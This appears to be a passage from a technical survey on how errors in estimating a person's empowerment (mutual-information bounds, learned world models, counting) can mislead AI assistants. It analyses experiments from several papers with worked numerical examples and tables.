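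The shortfall can be large when the noise is usually small but occasionally huge. For example, a tool might place an object with a noise variance of 0.01 on 99% of uses and slip on the other 1%, with a variance of 100. The overall variance is about 1. With a signal of 15, a normal model gives an estimate of 2.0 bits, but the inequality shows that the true capacity is at least 5.1 bits. The normal model would therefore rank this tool below one with steady noise of 1 and a signal of 63, which has a capacity of 3 bits. Jian and colleagues found that the noise in channels fitted to brain recordings often departs from the normal distribution, and there is no obvious reason to expect household noise to be closer to normal.

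### How far a wrong model can shift empowerment

For a finite list of actions, a general inequality limits the model error. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Let $n$ be the number of actions, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance, over all actions, between the model's distribution of outcomes and the true one. Then for $\varepsilon \leq 1 - 1/n$,

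$$\left|\mathcal{E}_{\hat p}(s) - \mathcal{E}(s)\right| \;\leq\; \varepsilon\log_2(n-1) + h(\varepsilon),$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\varepsilon$.

The proof has three steps:

1. Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, proved that the right-hand side limits the change in the conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ when the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ moves by at most $\varepsilon$.
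2. If the same source distribution feeds the true channel and the model, $H(X)$ is the same in both, so the limit also applies to the mutual information.
3. If the mutual information changes by at most some amount for every source, the maximum over sources changes by at most that amount too. *Continuity of Channel Parameters and Operations under Various DMC Topologies* (2017) gives this argument in its proof that capacity is continuous.

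The two unreliable buttons show that the limit can't be improved in general. A model that treats the buttons as perfect is wrong by 0.3 for each one. The resulting estimate is 1 bit instead of 0.12, and the difference of 0.88 bits is exactly $h(0.3)$.

| Largest error $\varepsilon$ | Limit for 5 moves | Limit for the 3,125 sequences of five moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 5% | 0.39 bits | 0.87 bits |
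| 10% | 0.67 bits | 1.63 bits |

The ranking of two situations is guaranteed to be correct only if their values in the model differ by more than the sum of their error limits, because one value could be too high and the other too low. With five moves and an error of 5% in both situations, the difference has to exceed 0.77 bits, a third of the most that five moves can convey.

The inequality does not depend on the number of outcomes, which is useful for assistants because a room has far more possible states than a person has moves. *Efficient Approximation of Channel Capacities* (2014) quotes a similar inequality that depends on the number of actions or the number of outcomes, whichever is larger. The paper's algorithm cannot handle channels in which some outcomes have zero probability, so it replaces those zeros with small positive probabilities. It then computes upper and lower bounds on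 the altered channel's capacity and widens them by the largest error the change could cause. A designer who knew $\varepsilon$ could widen an assistant's estimates in the same way.

However, designers seldom know $\varepsilon$. The inequality requires the worst error over all actions, including unrecorded ones, but models are usually evaluated by their average error on recorded data. For effective empowerment, the average error over the person's own actions is enough, because the source distribution is fixed.

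The inequality also covers the worst case, and many prediction errors don't change the computed empowerment. A model that places every outcome a metre too far to the left may have the maximum total variation error, yet it gives the right empowerment because the outcomes remain just as distinguishable. Errors matter when they make the effects of different actions look more or less alike than they are.

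### Noise taken for control, and control for noise

Fitting a model to few observations can make coincidence look like control, as plain counting did with the eight dead buttons and eight random events. Suppose a designer records one press of each button and fits a model that predicts one definite outcome per button. The recordings contain about five different events on average, so the empowerment computed from the model is about 2.4 bits, although the person has none. The estimate stays at about 2.4 bits even if the designer runs the model a million times.

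Leaving something out of the state causes the opposite mistake. Salge and colleagues note that if an agent groups together states that behave differently, its predictions become more uncertain and its empowerment values fall. Suppose a person can press a light switch or leave it alone. If they know whether the lamp is on, they can predict the result of either choice, so the choice is worth one bit. A model that doesn't record whether the lamp was on predicts light half the time whether or not the person presses the switch, so it values the choice at zero bits.

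The choice of state variables can also raise the estimate in some situations relative to others, even when the model makes no false predictions. Karl and colleagues trained four simulated balls in a box to raise their own empowerment, using a model learned from data. Each ball observed its position, its velocity and 40 laser distance readings. The balls kept away from the walls, which absorb any push towards them, but they also moved closer to one another. Karl and colleagues explain that nearby balls change the laser readings more. An assistant with such a sensor could estimate higher empowerment for a person just because they are standing in a crowded part of the room.

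Karl and colleagues judged their method by the behaviour it produced. With learned dynamics, a single ball moved to the centre of its box and a two-legged robot learned to balance. This behaviour shows that the estimates distinguished very different situations, such as standing and lying on the floor, but it is weak evidence that they can capture the smaller differences between two habitable rooms.

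### Errors that grow with the horizon

A model usually predicts several steps ahead by applying its one-step prediction repeatedly, so small errors accumulate. If every one-step prediction is within 1% of the truth in total variation, a five-step prediction may be off by up to 5%. The number of possible action sequences also grows with each step. For a person with five possible moves at each step, the limit on the model error therefore rises from 0.10 bits for one step to 0.87 bits for five.

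Some shortcuts bias the accumulated error in one direction. In early work on empowerment from learned models, Jung and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to recorded transitions. It predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with more variance where data are scarce. To predict several steps ahead, they fed the mean of each prediction into the next one and dropped the variance. They noted that this tends to underestimate the variance of the final prediction, but considered the error negligible for their horizons of three to five steps.

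In a noisier setting, the shortcut can reverse a ranking within five steps. Suppose a person gives an object five independent pushes in each of two rooms, and each step adds noise of 1. In room B, each push has a signal of 3 and the effects accumulate, so after five steps the signal is 15, the noise is 5 and the pushes convey 1 bit. The shortcut counts only the last step's noise and gives 2 bits. In room A, each push has a signal of 8, but a spring returns the object to its starting point before each push, so only the last push and the last step's noise count. The true value there is 1.6 bits, which the shortcut computes correctly. The shortcut therefore ranks room B first, although the person has more control in room A.

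Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) had to avoid the same mistake in *VIScore*, which studies models that compress camera images into an internal state and predict how that state will change as a robot acts. Their version of the Gaussian formula compares the spread of end states that different actions produce with the model's own prediction error. Comparing several steps of movement with one step of error would have made the result far too high, so they scaled the one-step error up to the total error they observed after several steps. This scaling assumes that the errors keep pointing in the same directions as the horizon grows. They did not check this assumption, and they acknowledge that their experiments could not detect the resulting bias.

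### Rarely visited states and untried actions

Where a model has seen little data, its estimate depends on how the designer treats its uncertainty. If it counts as noise in the outcome, as in the Gaussian formula, unfamiliar situations score low, as they do with a decoder fitted mostly to familiar ones. Jung and colleagues did the reverse, because they wanted their agent to explore. With $u$ for the uncertainty of a prediction, $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ for its extremes, and $M$ for the number of action sequences, they adjusted each score as follows:

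$$\tilde{\mathcal{E}} = \hat{\mathcal{E}} + \frac{u - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\left(\log M - \hat{\mathcal{E}}\right).$$

At maximum uncertainty, a state gets the highest possible score. With 125 possible action sequences that maximum is 7 bits, so a dead end with no empowerment would score 3.5 bits if the model's uncertainty were halfway between its extremes. Scoring states this way worked well for a pendulum that had to swing itself upright. The agent settled into steady behaviour after three episodes, while a standard exploring algorithm, which also had to learn an explicit goal, needed between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided the states. An agent that explores for itself corrects its optimism by visiting the state and updating the model, but an assistant would be sending a person there to find out.

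The maximisation in the definition of empowerment creates a similar problem with untried actions. Jung and colleagues defend the maximisation by describing a state where 99 actions have the same effect and the hundredth has a different one. The agent has two distinct options, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but choosing evenly among the actions conveys only 0.08 bits. If all hundred actions really have the same effect but the model wrongly predicts a different effect for one, the estimate of empowerment is 1 bit instead of zero, because the maximisation gives that action half of the probability. The estimate of effective empowerment is off by only 0.08 bits for a person who picks evenly, and is correct for someone who never takes that action.

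### What the person can do

A model of the world also needs a list of the person's possible actions. The capacity is maximised over the listed actions, so a false entry never lowers it and a missing entry never raises it. For example, suppose a wheelchair user is in a hall with four doors, three of which are at the top of steps. An assistant that assumes the person can climb steps estimates 2 bits of empowerment, but the person can use only one door and so has 0 bits. The assistant therefore ranks this hall above one with two level doors, which would give the person 1 bit.

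Jung and colleagues wrote such lists by hand. Their list for a jointed robot gymnast began with a full-strength push in either direction. These two actions could swing the robot up but not hold a handstand, so the researchers added a third that runs a purpose-built balancing controller. They could do this because they knew the robot's equations. Yang and colleagues raise the same difficulty for assistants in shared spaces. An assistant that also protects bystanders' empowerment must know what each bystander can do, a requirement they call potentially unrealistic.

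### What other people will do

Other people's actions also affect the channel, so every estimate contains an assumption about them. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) build this assumption into the Gaussian formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They treat the other agents' actions as extra noise in each agent's channel, and the agent's empowerment is the channel's capacity with that noise included.

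Suppose a person in a shared workshop has a signal of 63 and noise of 1, which is worth 3 bits when nobody else is there. A colleague who moves things around at random adds noise of 8, and the value falls to 1.5 bits. A private room with a signal of 15 and noise of 1 offers 2 bits, so an assistant that ignores the colleague wrongly ranks the workshop first. But if the person can fully predict how the colleague moves things, the movement shifts the outcomes without adding noise, and the workshop is still worth 3 bits. An assistant that assumes random movement then wrongly prefers the private room.

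When Shah and colleagues calculate empowerment, they assume that every agent spreads its actions to maximise its own capacity. In the same algorithm, when an agent then picks an action to raise another agent's empowerment, it assumes that everyone else does nothing at that step.

#### The frozen bystander

Yang and colleagues' grid world also contains a bystander. Their assistant estimates the user's empowerment by simulating three steps from the current state. Their definition of empowerment uses the user's whole sequence of actions, but the simulation varies only the first one. All other moves are random, including the bystander's and the assistant's own. In the actual environment, the user and the bystander take shortest paths to their goals. Everyone therefore behaves differently in the simulation than they actually do, and the estimate does not reflect how reliably the assistant clears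 the user's path.

They compared this assistant with one that infers the user's goal and pursues it. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's estimated empowerment over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acts at random. Each row below covers 100 random layouts and includes standard errors.

| What the assistant can do | Disempowers the bystander when maximising empowerment | Disempowers the bystander when inferring goals |
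|---|---|---|
| Move any box | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the low 27% to the assumption that the bystander moves at random. They think the assistant already anticipates the bystander's movements and so has no reason to stop them, while the goal-inferring assistant treats them as interference.

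The experiment cannot confirm this explanation. It varied the assistant's objective and abilities but never the assumption about the bystander, and the two objectives differ in many other ways. The theory also suggests an opposite effect. A bystander who wanders at random adds noise to the user's channel, so freezing the bystander should raise the user's estimated empowerment if the simulated bystander stays frozen too. A direct test would keep the objective and replace the random bystander in the simulation with one that walks to a goal. The outcome measure may also need to change, because Yang and colleagues estimate the bystander's empowerment with the same random simulation.

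### Estimated empowerment and success at a task

Wu and colleagues studied how empowerment inside a learned model relates to practical success. They saved versions of their models, called checkpoints, throughout training. For each checkpoint, they estimated empowerment from small random changes to recorded expert actions and measured how often a planner using it completed its task. The tasks, none of which involved a person, were pushing a T-shaped block, moving a jointed arm, and navigating between two rooms.

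On each task, higher estimates correlated with more success up to a point, which Wu and colleagues call a knee, but only weakly beyond it.

| Task | Knee | Correlation below the knee | Correlation above the knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 129 nats | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Moving an arm | 65 nats | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Two rooms | 59 nats | 0.82 | 0.44 |

All the checkpoints for a task model the same world and the same possible actions, so the robot's real empowerment is the same for all of them, and the differences in the estimates come from the models. Because the formula treats prediction error as noise, a model that predicts better yields a higher estimate. That probably explains much of the strong correlation below the knee, where better predictions also lead to better plans. Part of the drop in correlation above the knee may be statistical, since correlations tend to weaken when the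 data cover a narrower range.

The estimates were hard to compare across tasks. On the checkpoints that Wu and colleagues used for development, the rank correlation between empowerment and success was 0.71 to 0.86 within each task but 0.40 with the three tasks pooled. The pooled correlation was only 0.12 for checkpoints from other training methods. They therefore capped empowerment at 82 nats and combined it with two other measures, which raised the pooled correlations to 0.88 for the development checkpoints and 0.75 for the others. An assistant that compares empowerment in a kitchen and a garage is closer to the pooled case, although it compares situations within one model and Wu and colleagues compared different models.

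One of the other two measures is how far a search can exploit a model's errors. Wu and colleagues took 64 recorded actions, set the goal for each to the state the action had reached, and searched for an action that the model predicted would end closer to that goal. Since the recorded action had reached the goal exactly, every apparent improvement was an error in the model. Checkpoints with fewer false improvements had higher success rates, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.89 on the development checkpoints.

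An assistant runs the same kind of search when it looks for the situation with the highest estimated empowerment. Suppose it compares 100 situations with equal true empowerment, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. The highest estimate will be about 0.75 bits too high on average, because the search selects the situation whose empowerment the model overestimates most. If the assistant also considered a situation that was truly 0.5 bits better, and the model estimated it correctly, the assistant would usually still choose one of the other 100.

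## Tests against known answers

All the errors described so far affect the final estimate, but researchers can't determine the size of these errors from the estimate alone. They can measure the error only where they can also calculate the true value. They have often done this for mutual information in artificial data, but for empowerment only in small worlds.

### Artificial data

For the standard test, in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole and colleagues drew pairs of vectors $x$ and $y$ of 20 normally distributed numbers each. Each number in $x$ has the same correlation $\rho$ with its counterpart in $y$, so the true value is

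$$I(X;Y) = -10\log_2(1-\rho^2).$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 4.2 bits and a correlation of 0.8 gives 14.7 bits. They raised the correlation in steps while training critics on fresh batches of 64 pairs. In a harder version, they also mixed the numbers in $y$ at random and cubed the results. Both operations are reversible, so they leave the mutual information unchanged, but they make the relationship nonlinear.

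InfoNCE levelled off at its ceiling of 6 bits. The NWJ estimates followed the true value but scattered widely around it. On the cubed data, a bound between the two gave the best results, at a setting that raises the ceiling to 12.6 bits. No method was both accurate and stable when the true value was high.

Poole and colleagues then repeated the Gaussian test with perfect critics. The trade-off between bias and variance remained, so it comes from the bounds and not just from training the critic. Once InfoNCE reached its ceiling, its underestimate grew by one bit for every further bit of mutual information.

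They also compared the gradient of each bound (how it responds to small changes in the correlations) with the gradient of the true mutual information. This matters for an assistant that learns by raising its estimate, because the gradient determines the direction in which it changes. Bounds close to InfoNCE had the most accurate gradients when the mutual information and the batches were small, while bounds close to NWJ had the most accurate gradients when both were large.

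Song and Ermon ran similar tests, raising the true value by 2 nats every 4,000 training steps. They also tested a method that models the probability distributions themselves and computes the mutual information from them. It was the most accurate method on the Gaussian data but performed poorly on the cubed data. They introduced SMILE, a version of MINE that limits how much any one pair can contribute to the average of $e^f$. Its variance was up to nearly a hundred times lower than NWJ's, with similar bias.

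The limit can also introduce bias. In the earlier room with 1,024 reliable outcomes, a perfect critic gives a matching pair a weight of 1,024. If SMILE caps weights at $e^5$, or about 148, the average weight falls from 1 to 0.15 and the estimate is 12.7 bits instead of 10. Collecting more samples does not remove this error. In the room with 100 outcomes, no weight reaches the cap and the error is only 0.01 bits.

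Within each version of the Gaussian test, the datasets differ only in their correlation. An estimator whose estimates rise with the true value will rank them correctly however biased it is, so a good result is weak evidence about situations that differ in other ways. Comparing the two versions is more informative. They have the same mutual information at each step, so any difference between the estimates is a state-dependent error. That difference was large for the method that models the distributions.

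### Consistency checks on images

Nobody knows the true mutual information between real images, but it has to obey certain rules. Song and Ermon checked whether estimators obey three of these rules on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). In each test, $X$ was one or two images and $Y$ was their top rows.

1. With no rows visible, the estimate should be zero, and it should not fall as more rows appear.
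2. Adding a second copy of the same image to $X$, and fewer of its rows to $Y$, should leave the estimate unchanged, because the copy contains nothing new.
3. Using two independent images instead of one should double the estimate.

InfoNCE and SMILE passed the first two tests. MINE failed the second test on MNIST, possibly because of numerical problems. The method that models the distributions failed the first test, and it failed the second on CIFAR10.

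The third test gave almost the opposite results. The method that models the distributions always nearly doubled its estimate when given two images instead of one. InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE came close to doubling theirs only when very few rows were visible. With more rows, their estimates for two images were about the same as for one.

Under the third rule, a person's empowerment with two independent control panels is the sum of the empowerment each panel provides. If an estimator gives the same value for two panels as for one, an assistant that follows it has no reason to repair the second panel when it breaks. But images share far more information than a person's next few actions can convey, so this failure matters most for long or precise action sequences. The failures on the first test are more relevant for single steps, where the true values are small.

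Song and Ermon concluded that when a system does well by maximising a variational estimate of mutual information, its success may have little to do with mutual information itself.

### Hundreds of measured variables

Both sets of Gaussian tests used unlimited fresh data, so the critics could not memorise their examples. Abdelaleem and colleagues (2025) tested estimators on a fixed dataset with far more variables. They started with ten pairs of correlated numbers that share 4 bits in total and passed each side through a fixed random neural network with 500 outputs. The estimators received only the 500-dimensional vectors.

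With a fixed dataset, the estimate on the training examples rose past the true value with no visible change in its curve at that point. The estimate on held-out examples rose, then collapsed. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore used the training estimate at the point where the held-out estimate peaked. With this rule, InfoNCE and SMILE both came close to 4 bits after a few hundred samples, fewer than the number of measured variables.

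The result depended on having only ten hidden pairs. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 pairs, the InfoNCE estimate stayed well below 4 bits even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs it recovered almost nothing, because each pair contributed only 0.008 bits, which is very hard to distinguish from chance. The critic also has to be flexible enough to represent all the hidden variables.

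Suppose a person has 4 bits of influence in each of two rooms, spread over ten strongly responding objects in the first and a hundred weakly responding objects in the second. With equal amounts of data, the estimate would be about right for the first room and far too low for the second. An assistant that relied on the estimate would prefer the person to have strong control over a few objects rather than the same total influence spread over many.

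The amount of data may also affect the comparison. Abdelaleem and colleagues extrapolated from subsets of the data and estimated 4.12 ± 0.23 bits from 256 samples and 3.71 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384. The second estimate is further from the true value, which lies outside its error bar. They attribute this to training on small batches of fixed size. The gap between the estimates could partly be chance, but 0.4 bits is enough to reverse a close ranking.

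High values remained difficult to estimate. When the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE stopped near its ceiling of 7 bits, and SMILE greatly overestimated it as the dataset grew. Estimates stayed close to 8 bits with a version of SMILE that adds random noise to its learned representations and penalizes how much information they retain.

Abdelaleem and colleagues also tested images of handwritten digits. Each pair showed two different examples of the same digit, one rotated and rescaled and the other covered in noise. The images share only the identity of the digit, so their mutual information is 3.32 bits. The estimate from 16,384 pairs was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, and the researchers expect estimates from fewer than about 4,000 pairs to be too low. A household robot may collect that many examples across a whole home, but seldom for each situation it has to compare.

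### EELMA against direct counting

Song and colleagues compared EELMA, their estimator for language-model agents, with direct computation in two text games. In the first, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid with four boxes. In one layout the boxes enclosed the agent, in another they left a route open, and in a third the agent could push them. In the second game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with four disks on three rods in which a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The researchers generated 800 sequences of play and compared the two methods state by state.

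EELMA ranked the layouts correctly, with the enclosed agent lowest and the agent that could push boxes highest. In the Tower of Hanoi, it gave higher values to configurations with disks spread over several rods, which allow more moves. Rank correlations between EELMA and direct computation ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When the game descriptions followed a fixed format, the root-mean-square error was 0.056 bits in the grid and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

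These errors are large relative to the true values. The typical error was about two fifths of the average effective empowerment in the grid (0.134 bits) and more than half of the average in the Tower of Hanoi (0.295 bits).

The "direct" values are also estimates, which Song and colleagues obtained by plain counting from recorded play. Counting has the upward bias described in the first section. For a configuration with three moves, ten possible later configurations and 100 visits, the bias would be about 0.13 bits, which is close to EELMA's typical error in that game. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the counting. If both methods use the same recordings, they may also share errors that would not show up in the comparison.

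#### When the wording varies

People and web pages describe the same situation in many ways. Song and colleagues had a language model rephrase each description, so that "the agent is at (2, 3)" might become a sentence about an agent sitting comfortably at that position. Counting then fails because it treats every new sentence as a new state. If each sentence occurs once, each state has a single recorded action, and the actions appear to carry no information. Counting's typical error rose to 0.302 bits in the grid and 0.438 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. EELMA's errors were 0.048 and 0.127 bits, slightly lower than with the fixed format.

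A second set of results in the same paper is much less favourable. It gives the averages over all states, in bits:

| Method | Grid | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, fixed format (taken as the truth) | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA, fixed format | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.155 | 0.025 |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.011 | 0.082 |

EELMA's average for the Tower of Hanoi is 0.27 bits too low when the wording is varied. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average error, so the reported root-mean-square error of 0.127 bits cannot describe the same run with the states weighted the same way. Song and colleagues acknowledge that EELMA's estimates get substantially worse in this game, and suggest that the rephrasing may not have preserved the disks' positions.

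If these averages are right, EELMA ranks the two games in the wrong order when the wording varies. It gives the grid 0.155 bits and the Tower of Hanoi 0.025, although the Tower of Hanoi has the higher true value. Counting has far larger errors in the grid but still ranks the games correctly, which could be luck with only two games. The grid averages also confirm that EELMA is not a lower bound in practice, since both of its estimates there exceed the counted value.

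Choices unrelated to the game also changed the accuracy. On the rephrased grid, the typical error ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits across three pretrained models that convert the text to vectors, and the smallest model was the most accurate. The error was 0.107 bits when the researchers left the model's weights fixed, and training collapsed when they retrained all the weights or just the last two layers.

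#### What a rank correlation leaves open

An assistant that picks the situation with the highest estimate needs the top of the ranking to be right. A rank correlation gives the top no special importance. For $n$ states it is

$$R_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a state's positions in the two rankings. The Tower of Hanoi with four disks has 81 configurations. Suppose an estimator places the worst one first and keeps the other 80 in the correct order. Its rank correlation is 0.93.

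A single mistake lowers the rank correlation more when there are fewer states, but the correlation can still be high when the top-ranked state is wrong. If configurations that differ only in the names of the rods count as one, 14 are left. An estimator that ranks the tenth best first and orders the rest correctly still has a rank correlation of 0.80, the bottom of EELMA's range. Song and colleagues do not report how often EELMA's top-ranked state matched the true one, so their results do not show whether it finds the best state nearly always or seldom.

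### An estimator for recorded data

EELMA measures effective empowerment, so these comparisons do not test the maximisation in the definition of empowerment. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) attempt the maximisation using only recorded data. They give an agent 50 "skills", each a different way of behaving, and define empowerment as the most information that a randomly chosen skill can provide about a later state. With 50 skills, this quantity can't exceed about 5.6 bits.

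The recordings don't contain these skills, so the method has to work out where each one would lead. It uses the fact that the future from one state consists of that state itself and the future from the next. With $z$ for the skill, $x$ for the action, $s'$ for the next state and $y$ for a state at a random later time,

$$p^z(y \mid s,x) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}(y=s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[p^z(y \mid s')\big],$$

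where $\mathbf{1}(y=s)$ is one if $y$ is the present state and zero otherwise. Each recorded step therefore supplies a training example, whatever behaviour produced it. The algorithm learns these distributions and simultaneously changes the skills to make their futures easier to tell apart. A penalty keeps their actions close to the recorded ones. The final estimate is the mutual information between skill and later state under the learned distributions.

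Garg and colleagues did not compare their estimates with true values, because computing true empowerment over all possible policies is intractable in their continuous environments. Instead they judged whether maps of the estimates looked right. With a simulated four-legged robot and a ball, the estimate peaked around the ball, which the robot could push, dribble or leave. In one maze it peaked at the junctions, and in another it dropped at the entrances of teleporters that send the agent to a random exit.

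These maps are plausible, but someone who knows what a map should look like can adjust settings such as the penalty until the map matches. On a dataset where the robot nearly always dribbled when it was close to the ball, a penalty ten times larger produced a map with low empowerment exactly at the ball. All the skills produced dribbling there, so their futures looked alike. Garg and colleagues recognised the error because they expected a peak at the ball. A designer may have no such expectation for a person in an unfamiliar home, and the same error would steer an assistant away from the place where the person can do most.

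The average estimate also barely changed when Garg and colleagues varied the random noise in the agent's actions by a factor of 1,000. This is surprising because they add the noise to prevent empowerment in a deterministic world from reaching its ceiling wherever the skills' paths stay apart. The best skills' paths may stay far enough apart that the noise doesn't matter. The cause could also be the estimator, which represents each skill's future as a normal distribution of fixed width in a learned space. We can't tell which explanation is right without the true empowerment values.

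They also adapted four other estimators to recorded data, and none produced a comparable map. A contrastive method adapted from EELMA captured only coarse trends. A method based on the Donsker–Varadhan bound gave virtually unbounded values, in line with the high variance that Song and Ermon describe. But these two methods and a third measure a different quantity, how much information a single recorded action gives about the future, so their maps could differ without being wrong.

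The fourth method assigned its skill labels after seeing the outcomes and reached its ceiling almost everywhere. It never uses the agent's actions, so it can't distinguish variety the agent causes from variety due to chance. In the earlier room with eight dead buttons and eight random events, it could label each event as a separate skill and return 3 bits.

There is some indirect evidence that the new estimates are useful. When Garg and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching states with high estimates, the agents learned better on five of nine combinations of task and dataset and about equally well on the other four. Those four included both combinations with the robot and the ball, a task that had one of the most convincing maps.

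### High estimates without success

Song and colleagues also compared EELMA's estimates with how well agents performed real tasks. Performance is not the true value of empowerment, so a mismatch may mean that the estimate is wrong, or that it is correct but the empowerment it measures does not help with the task.

Three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 were tested on tau-bench, a benchmark where agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. On airline tasks, the empowerment estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did performance. On retail tasks, where the models completed only 3–7% of requests, the estimates fell as model size increased. The weaker models invented many different invalid tool calls, and the system answered with many different error messages.

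Whether this is an estimation error depends on what counts as the outcome. Suppose an agent picks at random among eight invalid calls, each of which produces a different message. The call completely determines the text on the screen, so an estimate of 3 bits is correct if that text is the outcome. But no invalid call changes the shop's records, so the true value is zero if the outcome is the state of those records. Song and colleagues define empowerment over underlying states but compute it from text. The high scores are errors by their definition, but even a perfect critic with unlimited samples of the same text would reproduce them.

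On tasks set in a copy of the discussion site Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly, but its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 attempts it left the test site, most often for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say that this artificially inflated the estimate, but they also call it genuine control that was irrelevant to the task. Genuine control is the better description of most of these visits, because an agent that enters an address and arrives there has determined where it ends up. A correct estimate should therefore count them. But about a fifth of the pages it reached outside the test site were blank, which looks more like confusion than control.

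In a third mismatch, GPT-4o had the highest score of three OpenAI models on shopping tasks, 0.69 bits, but completed the fewest tasks, 24 of 187. Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning about prices, rather than navigating the site, limited performance.

Even when estimates follow performance, they can reflect the agent's competence as well as its options. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment in a grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the grid and the available moves were the same. An assistant that estimates effective empowerment could likewise give a room a low score because the person in it is tired or confused, and prefer another room with fewer options.

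Estimates were also harder to compare across kinds of task. On three of the four WebArena sites, the rank correlation between estimate and performance was 0.83 to 0.94, though each correlation was based on only four agents. With all four sites pooled, it was 0.39. Simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour is still did worse, reaching at most 0.16. Wu and colleagues found a similar drop when they pooled their robot tasks.

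### Exact values and the person's goals

Both kinds of problem can affect a learned estimate, but only the second can affect an exact calculation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated empowerment exactly in a simulation and compared it with the information that outcomes carry about a person's goal. Each state offers eight actions and five possible outcomes, with random probabilities linking actions to outcomes. Every outcome is a possible goal, and the person always picks the action most likely to achieve the current goal.

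The two scores had the same best state in only 57.8% of environments, despite a mean rank correlation of 0.751. The correlation is Kendall's tau, which equals $2q-1$ when two scores order a fraction $q$ of all pairs of states the same way. A mean of 0.751 therefore implies that, on average, the scores agree on about 88% of pairs and disagree on about 150 of the 1,225 pairs in each environment.

Kendall's tau is usually lower than the rank correlation that Song and colleagues used. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.751 corresponds to about 0.92 on their scale, near the top of EELMA's range. The simulation compares two exact scores instead of an estimate with the truth, so its 57.8% does not apply to EELMA. But it shows that two rankings can agree this closely and still often have different best states.

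Agreement fell as people had more options, from a tau of 0.86 with four actions and three goals to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the simulation also makes agreement more likely, because every outcome is something the person might want. Most homes, by contrast, contain many things that a person can change but has no reason to.

#### The toggle board

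Their toggle-board example removes this advantage. A person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. A robot can choose between two interfaces. The first is a board with seven switches that affect no goal, and while it is active the person cannot reach any goal. The second makes all four goals reachable and freezes the switches.

With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each step. That makes eight distinguishable choices, or 3 bits, three times over. With the useful interface, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories:

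$$3\log_2 8 = 9 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2(4\times 3+1) \approx 3.7 \text{ bits}.$$

A robot that maximises exact empowerment therefore chooses the board, and the person never reaches a goal. The margin grows without limit as the number of switches and steps increases. Even a board with two switches scores 4.8 bits with three steps.

These figures count the whole history of states. If only the final state is counted, the switches still score higher than the useful interface. Three steps can leave at most three of the seven switches flipped, which gives 64 possible final patterns, or 6 bits. The useful interface has five possible final states, or 2.3 bits.

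Effective empowerment ranks these two interfaces correctly if the person pursues only the four goals. Such a person ignores the switches, so the board scores zero. The useful interface scores 2 bits when the four goals are equally common, because the outcome identifies the goal.

Effective empowerment also fails on another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. A person has two equally likely goals and an interface that achieves the chosen one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. The outcome identifies the person's choice whenever the interface works, so the score is 0.9 bits. If the connections are swapped, so that each choice produces the other's outcome, the outcome still identifies the choice 90% of the time and the score is still 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want until they notice the swap and start choosing the opposite, as a real person probably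 would.

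## What happened when assistants acted on these estimates

An estimation error harms a person only when an assistant acts on it. Most experiments with assistants measure how often or how quickly the person succeeds, and few measure how accurate the estimate was. One early experiment comes closest to showing the harm an inaccurate estimate does, because two of its assistants differ only in how they score the person's options.

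### A person trapped by blocks

Du and colleagues simulated a person who walks towards a goal on a grid and can't move the heavy blocks in the way. An assistant can move a block to any free neighbouring square. It sees the person and the blocks, but not the goal. In one scenario, two blocks trap the person in a corner, and in the other, four blocks surround the person in the centre. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as failed if the person hadn't reached the goal within 1,000 steps. The average step counts below leave out failed trials.

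| How the assistant chooses | Success, corner | Steps, corner | Success, centre | Steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Counts end states | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
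| Measures the variance of end states | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

When goal inference fails, the assistant has moved a block onto the true goal. The person waits next to the block, which gives the assistant no further evidence, and the trial runs until time is up.

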